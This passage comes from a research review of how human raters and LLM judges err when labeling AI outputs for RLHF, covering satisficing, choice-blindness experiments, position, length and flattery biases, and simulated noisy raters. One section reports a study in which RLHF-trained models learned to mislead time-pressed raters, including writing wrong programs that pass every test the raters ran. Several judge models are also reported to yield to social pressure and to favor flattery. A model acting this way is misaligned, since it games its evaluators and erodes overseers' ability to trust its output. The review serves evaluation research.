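The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the table can't show how often people score a greeting the same way each time. It therefore doesn't show that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that others might sort borderline cases differently.

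Another problem with the sorting is that the researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine what preference anyone might have about it. That criterion made it almost certain that greetings, thanks and similar small talk would count as non-attitudes, and all 18 such cases did. The other seven non-attitudes were factual questions. None came from the four cases about contested values, although values are the paper's main concern. The filter also did not require the earlier conversation to match, so someone who scored the same "You're welcome!" 100 once and 50 another time may have been scoring how the whole conversation had gone.

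The four artifacts are the most suggestive of satisficing. A person who gives 47 to a reply that merely repeats the question has probably not read it. Some of the non-attitudes could also be what Krosnick called mental coin flips. But the paper's experiments don't include a sharper test that it lists, which is to show the same pair in both orders.

### The 13-point gap

Inconsistency matters more to a developer if it pushes the labels in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency tends toward permissiveness instead of canceling out.

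The inconsistency score doesn't use repeated items, though. It takes the variance of rater $a$'s scores on different requests within a theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, and divides it by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{E[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{random}}_{a}(t)]}.$$

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do overall. But a careful rater should score requests within a theme differently, because they can range from innocent to alarming. Someone who gives every request on a theme 100 gets 0, the best possible score.

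Differences in how people use the scale can produce part of the gap. Suppose a lenient rater scores five mild requests on one theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five serious requests on another theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100. The lenient rater's inconsistency is 0.27 on both themes. The strict rater's is 0.37 on the mild theme but only 0.12 on the serious one, where three scores hit the ceiling, for an average of 0.24. The strict rater, whose average harm rating is higher (72 against 45), looks more consistent only because the scale stops at 100. The difference in inconsistency is small in this example, so the ceiling may well not explain the whole correlation. Repeating items would show how much of the correlation remains.

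Dropping the less consistent raters also changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of requests. The simulation behind this figure draws five raters at a time and uses a score of 50 as the cutoff. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, without showing how these counts produce the 18.6%. Verdicts from panels of five also vary by chance. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. A fair comparison would be the share of verdicts that change when half the raters are dropped at random.

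The researchers leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would improve the reward model. A company would also struggle to screen them out in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits in the data barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

### Reasons given afterward

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment in which people choose between two faces and then have to explain their choice while looking at the face they rejected, and most don't notice the swap. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, participants had to write down their reasons. For four of those ten, the page showed only the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

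Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Language models then sorted the written reasons, with a manual check. In 21% of all swaps, people gave reasons that fit the swapped answer. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to show which answer they described, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 34.5%, people described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen.

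This is good evidence that a written reason is a poor check on a label. Some raters will defend a choice they didn't make if it is shown to them as their own. A developer who asks for justifications as quality control may get fluent explanations of labels the raters didn't choose.

The swap result is much weaker evidence about the first choice. Participants clicked on an answer before the swap, and nobody asked them to choose again. A person can read two answers carefully, pick the better one, and still miss the swap. The 34.5% who described their original choice had evidently taken in something about it. Wu argues that people who notice but keep quiet produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. That would be true if labeling platforms swapped the labels. But in ordinary labeling work, the developer receives the original click, so 91% is not an error rate for preference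 labels.

It probably doesn't measure blindness either. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. They may have suspected a glitch and wanted to get on with the job.

Satisficing doesn't clearly predict the result. If a rater accepted the first answer without reading the second, a swap would show them a text they had never seen. That should, if anything, make the swap easier to notice, unless the rater also skimmed the later page.

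The rate at which participants agreed with the dataset's original labels is more relevant to label quality. They agreed only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Suppose every pair has one right label and both sets of raters are independently right with probability $a$. They then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and 56.1% agreement implies that $a$ is about 67%. The agreement rate doesn't explain why the raters disagree. Many pairs may have been close calls, and people may want different things from an answer. Repeating some pairs a week later would help separate these possibilities, and Wu lists such a test as future work.

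### Judging against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a time limit and asked them to judge correctness instead of preference, so their judgments could be compared with a known right answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They also saw a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, most people could have read only about a fifth of a passage in that time. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct, and could run their own tests.

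The researchers measured errors on outputs from a model before and after RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preference labels from Arena.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
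| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. People used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. They also earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question but only $1.50 for a wrong one. Guessing at random between two answers would give an error rate of 50%, so a rate of 58.5% means that the arguments were leading people toward the wrong answer.

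This fits bounded rationality in Simon's broad sense. People with too little time to check a claim relied on how convincing it sounded. Their behavior in the programming task was closer to satisficing itself. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues built a stand-in for human judgment that accepts any program passing the two easiest tests. The stand-in's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between people's verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct was only 0.49.

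The rule "accept a program if it passes two easy tests" is an aspiration level, and it predicted the raters' verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did. After training against this rule, the model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the raters thought of. Its code was also harder to read, which left the raters more dependent on their tests. But the raters, who were students, may have wanted to test more and run out of time. All of them had ten minutes, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with five or thirty.

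There is also a serious objection to the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code and found that the training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can improve its score only by making its answers more convincing. When they repeated one of the two question-answering setups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and accuracy didn't appear.

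This undermines the claim that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and people accepted most of the wrong arguments they saw from the trained models, regardless of why the models produced them. A developer with a better training setup would presumably show raters fewer such arguments.

### Which predictions have had a test?

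The three experiments provide evidence on only some of what satisficing predicts. The case for the rest still relies on analogy with surveys and choices between sums of money.

| Prediction | Evidence from other settings | Evidence from people rating AI output |
|---|---|---|
| The option considered first has an advantage | About 2 points in telephone surveys, for the option heard last | None of the three experiments compares both orders for the same rater |
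| Harder tasks produce more shortcuts | Missed best options rose from 7% to 65% as sets of sums got larger and more complicated | Raters relied more on simple tests when programs were harder to read |
| Less time lowers the standard | Eye tracking under time pressure showed features of satisficing | High error rates under one fixed limit, with no comparison |
| Fatigue lowers the standard | A very small effect in telephone surveys | Not varied in the three experiments |
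| Pay for accuracy raises the standard | Follows from weighing effort against reward | Many errors despite a bonus, with no group that went without one |
| Some raters answer at random | Almost 10% gave 13 different qualities the same rating | Large swings on identical replies, which have several possible causes |

Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. A satisficer might favor a long answer because it looks thorough enough to accept without checking, but a long answer may also contain more of what the rater wants. Answer length therefore deserves its own experiment. Researchers could pad an answer without adding information and see whether raters with less time prefer the padded version more often.

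Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to watch for unusually fast labels because time pressure encourages satisficing. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but they take the effect from behavioral research and don't test it on their raters.

### Other reasons why raters disagree

People may disagree because they have different values. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, cites evidence that moral values influence what people find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. Two raters can read a joke with equal care and disagree about whether a chatbot should have told it. Treating the minority's labels as errors would then be wrong, and giving everyone more time wouldn't remove the disagreement.

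A rater's values can't easily explain why they give different answers to the same question. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If a rater choosing between two options departs from their usual answer in 15% of cases, independently each time, they would contradict themselves on about 25% of repeats. So even a rater with firm values may supply a fair number of labels that don't reflect those values.

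Raters may also understand the question differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third wants something they can act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated items won't reveal this, because each person can apply their own reading consistently. Clearer instructions should reduce this disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from real differences in values. But if a rater has picked the reading that is easiest to check, it is hard to tell satisficing from a difference in interpretation.

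Inattention is the simplest explanation for many of the odd scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and type of content. That variation is some evidence against inattention. But a person can pass a few checks and stop paying attention later, and the researchers themselves suspect that some raters had not read the replies that merely repeated the prompt. Krosnick would probably count much of this as strong satisficing. However, a lapse of attention can spoil the label even on a very easy pair, unlike stopping at the first acceptable answer.

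Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could also shift labels in a consistent direction. People who work for long periods with disturbing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. Shared conditions could also make raters' judgments less independent. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

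These numbers are assumptions, and the paper presents no data from preference raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people see large volumes of violent and abusive material. It is unknown whether preference raters work under similar conditions, or whether such conditions change their choices. Under the stress hypothesis, raters should favor comforting answers mainly in conversations about distress, loneliness or loss, and more strongly as their exposure grows. Raters who satisfice would instead favor whichever answer is easiest to accept, on any topic. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which companies and their labeling vendors rarely publish.

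## Do LLM judges take the same shortcuts as people?

Researchers know much more about the shortcuts of LLM judges than about those of human raters. They can give a model the same pair of answers a hundred times, in both orders, with and without padding, and earlier trials won't affect later ones. These tests have found many shortcuts that share names with human ones, such as favoring a position or a long answer. But the error profiles match only if the shortcuts also bias judgments in the same direction, by a similar amount, and on the same pairs.

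| Shortcut | People | LLM judges | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with statements | Lean toward "yes" | Lean toward "yes" or "no", depending on the model | Partial |
| Favoring a position | Small effect in surveys, little evidence for AI answers | From almost nothing to very strong | Varies by model and prompt |
| Favoring length | Tend to choose longer answers | Tend to choose longer answers, apparently even when the extra text is padding | Same direction, probably stronger in models |
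| Favoring lists and bold text | Yes | Yes | Same direction, with a similar size for lists |
| Favoring flattery | About evenly split on matched pairs | Strong preference | No |
| Favoring a confident tone | Mixed evidence | Mark down expressions of doubt | Probably not |
| Trusting citations | Little comparable evidence | Fake citations can mislead them | Unknown |
| Yielding to pressure | No test on the same task | Most models usually give in | Unknown |

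### Agreeing with statements

In the first large comparison, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from American opinion surveys and changed them in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or turning a choice into a statement to agree or disagree with. They also made versions that differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. They put each question in the resulting 2,578 pairs to nine models 50 times.

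No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five changes, and typos alone significantly shifted every model's answers. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to matching people, but typos still affected it on three of the five sets of questions. If a misspelled word can change a model's answer, a different answer after reordering the options may only show that the model is sensitive to wording in general.

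RLHF seemed to make the models less like people. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with RLHF, mostly reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, but they reacted more to typos, with effects 81% larger on average. The nine models are now old. The researchers also took the human findings from earlier studies and compared only the direction of the effects, so the experiment can't show whether the effects are the same size in models and people.

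Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at one of the five effects, people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people. Five models answered almost 38,000 versions of questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a clause is valid or void, while others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

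In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they picked the equivalent option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that models, unlike people, lean toward the word "no", even when it signals agreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun's counts also support nearly the opposite conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of neutral answers that meant void. Comparing the "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" questions is more informative. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so half of all answers should be "yes". Each model answered 3,394 English questions in each form.

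| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o has almost no lean. All five lean toward "yes" in Polish, but only two clearly do in German. The drop from the neutral question could be an order effect, because that question always named first the option that later became "yes". These results are weak evidence of human-like acquiescence, since the models may have misread the awkward "Do you disagree?"

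*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions with known right answers. Each question asked whether one statement follows from another, for example whether something that must be true is probably true. Most models leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" regardless of the logic, and the direction depended on the model. Only nine beat chance when each model was scored by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" was right and one for questions where "no" was right. A developer who asks a judge to confirm a suggested verdict could therefore reverse the bias just by switching to another model.

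### Favoring a position

Swapping two answers can't change which is better, so if a judge's verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 4.5.

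The order effect in the telephone surveys described earlier was about 1.1 points on the same measure. The median judge therefore had about four times as much position bias as the respondents, although four judges had less. The comparison is rough, because a short spoken question has little in common with two chatbot answers. There is still no good comparable figure for human raters of AI output.

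A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But on news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 cases in which Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and just one in which it chose whichever came first. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 273 and 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned much less toward the second summary, with counts of 68 and 38.

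The layout of the prompt can even reverse which position a judge favors. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed 24% to 53% of verdicts. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. With the article at the end, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the second summary in both orders 3.6 times as often as it picked the first in both. With the article at the start, it picked the first in both orders 52 times as often as the second.

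People's order effects also depend on how the options are presented. People tend to favor the first options on a written list but the last ones they hear on the phone. A listener's lack of time may explain the phone effect but not LLM judges' behavior, because the judges receive the whole prompt before they answer.

LLM judges can also be very consistent in their bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated items, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet both had a position bias of more than 12 points. Repeating items helps find weak human labels, but it can miss weak labels from an LLM judge unless the developer also swaps the order of the answers.

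### Length and formatting

People who vote on the public website Arena tend to choose longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that, in almost 50,000 of these votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. The paper compared this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge.

| Feature | People: winners / losers | GPT-4: winners / losers |
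|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% |

People and GPT-4 both tend to prefer longer answers and answers with bold text or lists. GPT-4's preference is stronger for length and bold text, but lists are about 1.2 times as common among winners as among losers for both. The table shows that emojis were also slightly more common among the answers that people preferred, which suggests a difference of degree, although Zhang and colleagues say that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis.

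These figures don't show whether the raters preferred length itself or what longer answers contain, and the people and GPT-4 judged different answers. To isolate GPT-4's response to formatting, the researchers removed a formatting feature from answers that had it and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with a list 76%, and the version with emojis 87%. The researchers didn't show these pairs to people.

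Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) the same altered pairs of answers. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote that version to be plainer, so that both texts in a pair were rewrites. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature.

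The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. In one example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became several times longer, mostly through phrases such as "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". Together with the Arena votes, this difference suggests that people like longer answers mainly for their content, while LLM judges also reward padding. The comparison doesn't show how a hurried person would judge, because the researchers didn't vary the time available.

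Across all five features, the models, including four reward models, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. If people are evenly split on a pair, the majority of three votes is decided largely by chance, and even a perfect judge will disagree with it half the time. It is better to compare how often each group prefers the altered answer.

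Length also predicted verdicts on the news summaries. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons in which a judge made a clear choice, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After they had each model revise its summaries until almost all were close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won 57% of the time. Bias may not explain all of the 74%, since 14 extra words can add another fact to a short summary.

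Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, with correlations between the length gap and the verdict of 0.01 or less. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer, as the Arena votes suggest they often are. The test pooled both orders of every pair, so any preference for length would cancel out if the sign of the length gap wasn't reversed along with the order. Someone would need to check this before concluding that newer judges no longer have length bias.

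### Flattery, confidence and authority

LLM judges and people differ most clearly on flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and paired a flattering answer, which eagerly agreed, with a more neutral one. LLM judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. With 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 10 points, which is too little to close the gap.

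Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* also found that people reward substance over flattery, by 2.5 to 1. It drew on more than 100,000 comparisons by people who had talked to two anonymous models. The company adds that models trained on the combined signal still learn to flatter. Human labels can therefore encourage flattery too, though probably less than labels from LLM judges would.

There is less evidence on confident language, but it suggests the same thing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not. In the paper's own tests, adding cues of confidence or length to identical summaries changed both the verdicts of LLM judges and their explanations. Other research has found that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers sound assertive. Both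 findings about people could be right if people are persuaded by bold claims they can't check but don't mind honest expressions of uncertainty. In that case, an answer that admits real doubt would be more likely to lose with an LLM judge than with a person.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM judges trust authority by having a language model add an invented book reference to the worse of two answers. In one example, the answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites a made-up textbook on "decimal comparison". A robust judge should keep its original verdict, because the reference adds nothing. Ye and colleagues tested only models, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who found that fabricated citations could make LLM judges less accurate. Chen and colleagues also tested people, and according to Tapwal and colleagues, the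 comparison revealed a tendency to overlook falsehoods and to be swayed by authority and attractive formatting.

A person might accept a fake reference because they decide that checking it isn't worth ten minutes. An LLM judge without a search tool can't check the reference, so if it accepts the fake, the cause is closer to a lack of information than to satisficing.

### Swapped choices and social pressure

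Wu ran a version of the swapped-choice experiment on fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The next message named the answer the model had not chosen as its choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the swap in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. People had failed to object to 91% of swaps, so at first glance the models did far better.

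But the models had a much easier task. A model's first reply stayed in its context, along with both answers, so it could catch the mistake by rereading them. People had to rely on memory and saw false evidence on the page, while the models were only given a false statement.

Wu then had the models give only a letter, without reasons, in their first reply. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. The rate rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six remained almost perfect. Wu takes this as evidence that some models had been matching text instead of monitoring their own judgments. That seems right for DeepSeek-R1, though even in this version it could still read the letter it had chosen.

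It may be impossible to make the two tests fully equivalent. People have a partial memory of their choice, which fades, while a model has a perfect record if it keeps the transcript and none otherwise.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if the model chose the answer that the dataset's human raters had rejected. Such a choice shows that the model disagreed with the raters, but not that it was unsure.

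In another condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer "much better" and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched to that answer 91.4% of the time. This median covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed the two manipulations for the remaining two models. No people were tested this way, so there is no human rate for comparison.

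People don't usually argue with a judge after it has produced a label, so this weakness matters mainly when the prompt already contains someone's opinion. Ye and colleagues test this by telling the judge that 90% of people believe one answer is better.

### Similar behavior, different causes

Satisficing explains human shortcuts as a way to save effort. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation to read an easy pair as a hard pair of the same length. It doesn't get tired over a batch, because each request starts afresh, and it gains nothing by finishing early. So even where an LLM judge and a tired rater both favor the first answer, better pay or a break will reduce this bias only in the rater.

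Position bias may come partly from how these models process text. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, notes that a typical language model processes each word using only the words before it. The model can therefore use the first option when processing the second, but not the reverse. This makes the two positions unequal for a reason other than saving effort, though it doesn't by itself predict which position the model will favor.

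Li applies satisficing theory to language models. Three versions of Llama 3.1 sorted 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, and Li reordered the options or asked which contributions were *not* the main one. Between 5% and 25% of labels changed, and the largest model's labels changed least. These are good checks for shallow answers, but they can't show that a model gave a shallow answer to save effort, because each reply was a single token and the models had no opportunity to do more work.

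Another possible cause is training on human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such labels can learn to prefer lists even if the original raters liked them only because they were quick to read.

Shuffling the answers turns a human habit of choosing the first one into noise in the preference labels. Position bias in LLM judges is therefore more likely to come from their architecture or from other training data, while a preference for long answers or lists could easily come from people.

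If LLM judges were satisficing, they should also take more shortcuts on harder pairs. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which a judge's verdict flipped were barely more alike than the rest (average similarity 0.876 versus 0.868). But nearly all their pairs were close, and they suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. That would resemble a person guessing, except that the judge keeps picking the same side.

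Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65% when judges could declare a tie and assessed each criterion separately. The judges tended to declare ties on more similar pairs, so they weren't just using ties to avoid a decision, as some survey respondents seem to do.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, found what looks like the reverse of the satisficing prediction. They rewrote the wrong answers in a set of test pairs to include features that LLM judges tend to favour, such as novelty. Across seven models, the error rate rose by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest errors before the rewriting, and by 5.5 to 6.8 points in coding, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple domains are more vulnerable. However, several judges were already close to guessing in the harder domains, which left little room for their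 error rates to rise.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty more directly. Survey research has found that people are easier to sway when they are less sure of their opinions. The models were not generally more likely to change their answers on questions where their original answers had varied more. This is some evidence that the models' answers shift for a different reason than people's do, at least in the older models tested.

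### Does more reasoning help?

The closest equivalent to effort in an LLM judge is the amount of text it writes while working out a verdict. Developers can usually adjust this amount, and increasing it is roughly like giving a person more time.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with and without a reasoning mode while varying features that shouldn't affect the verdict. Reasoning raised the consistency of verdicts from 73.9% to 83.5% in the answer-length tests. For the other biases, including position and majority opinion, average consistency rose from 83–91% to 91–94%.

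Norman and colleagues expected three reasoning models to have a position bias below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4, both well above the median. Reasoning didn't remove the bias, but these results don't show that it had no effect, because the three models differ in many other ways.

More reasoning doesn't always improve an LLM's judgments. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default reasoning setting and again at a higher one. It wrote about four times as much reasoning at the higher setting, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Its agreement on which proofs should pass was 84% both times, because the ten decisions that changed canceled out. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest.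 Some of its errors at the lowest setting do look like those of a rater who stops too soon.

The content of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. Tapwal and colleagues made LLM judges write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before stating a preference, and then base their scores on those notes alone. This made their verdicts much less sensitive to misleading labels. The same requirement would stop a person from choosing the first answer without reading the second, so it might help both kinds of rater, even if their shortcuts have different causes.

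## Can an LLM be made to err like a person?

Developers who want to forecast what users will prefer, or to test how a training method copes with human labels, can try to make an LLM judge err more like a person. Researchers have added random mistakes to the labels, described a particular person in the prompt, and given the model people's past choices to learn from. A model can come closer to people's average answers without making their mistakes, and few of the experiments checked for both.

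### Scripted mistakes

The simplest simulated rater is a few lines of code. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote one to stand in for people who train simulated robots by comparing pairs of short clips. The code has access to the reward that the robot really earned in each clip, so researchers can add mistakes and measure the harm exactly. It prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

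$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i} + e^{\beta R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^i_t,$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward at moment $t$ of clip $i$ and $H$ is the length of the clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings. A very high $\beta$ makes the better clip win every time, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives later moments more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

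The benchmark compares a perfect teacher with five others, each of which departs from it in one way.

| Teacher | Rule | Human habit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses with the probability above, with $\beta = 1$ | Noisy judgment |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong label 10% of the time | Slips |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ | Remembering the end of a clip best |
| Skipping | Gives no label if neither clip reaches a minimum reward | Refusing to choose between two failures |
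| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close | Having no clear preference |

Two learning algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On a task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs were more useful than perfect labels.

The skipping teacher has something like an aspiration level, but it applies when both clips are bad, whereas a satisficer errs when both are good. The order of the clips doesn't affect any of the teachers, so none can reproduce the habit of stopping at the first acceptable option. One more rule would add that habit, by accepting the first clip if its reward reaches the threshold. Lee and colleagues warn that there may be no single teacher that matches real people.

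Later work made the mistakes depend on the pair of clips being compared. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses simulated teachers that err more when two clips look alike or when the reward model can't easily separate them. With 10% to 40% of the labels corrupted, RIME, a method that finds and filters bad labels, did much worse in some settings than it had with random flips. Methods without any filter beat it in most settings. Random mistakes are easier to find because they contradict the labels around them, whereas mistakes that cluster on one kind of pair can look like a real preference.

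These teachers still err differently from people. One gives the wrong label on every pair below a cutoff, although a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. The researchers also assume that a mistake is equally likely in either order, which again rules out early stopping. They report that language models' errors resemble this patterned noise, and take this as a sign that the models simulate realistic people. But they compare language models with scripted teachers, so they can't show that people err in the same way.

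### AlpacaFarm's noisy raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) added scripted mistakes to LLM-simulated raters. They wanted a cheap test bed for comparing training methods before paying for human labels, so the simulated raters had to affect training as people do, not just agree with people on most pairs.

AlpacaFarm made 13 simulated raters by using several OpenAI models and varying the prompt format, the examples and the number of pairs per request. It flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels. For comparison, it also collected labels from 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

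Before the flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, while another person agreed with that majority on 66%. Some single GPT-4 prompts agreed with it slightly more often, up to 68%. But a single prompt gave nearly the same labels every time. Dubois and colleagues measured how much labels varied using what they called variance, the rate at which a label from a source disagrees with the majority of three others from that source.

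| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimization in training | Human win rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| 13 simulated raters, no flips | 0.26 | Used only for evaluation | Used only for evaluation |
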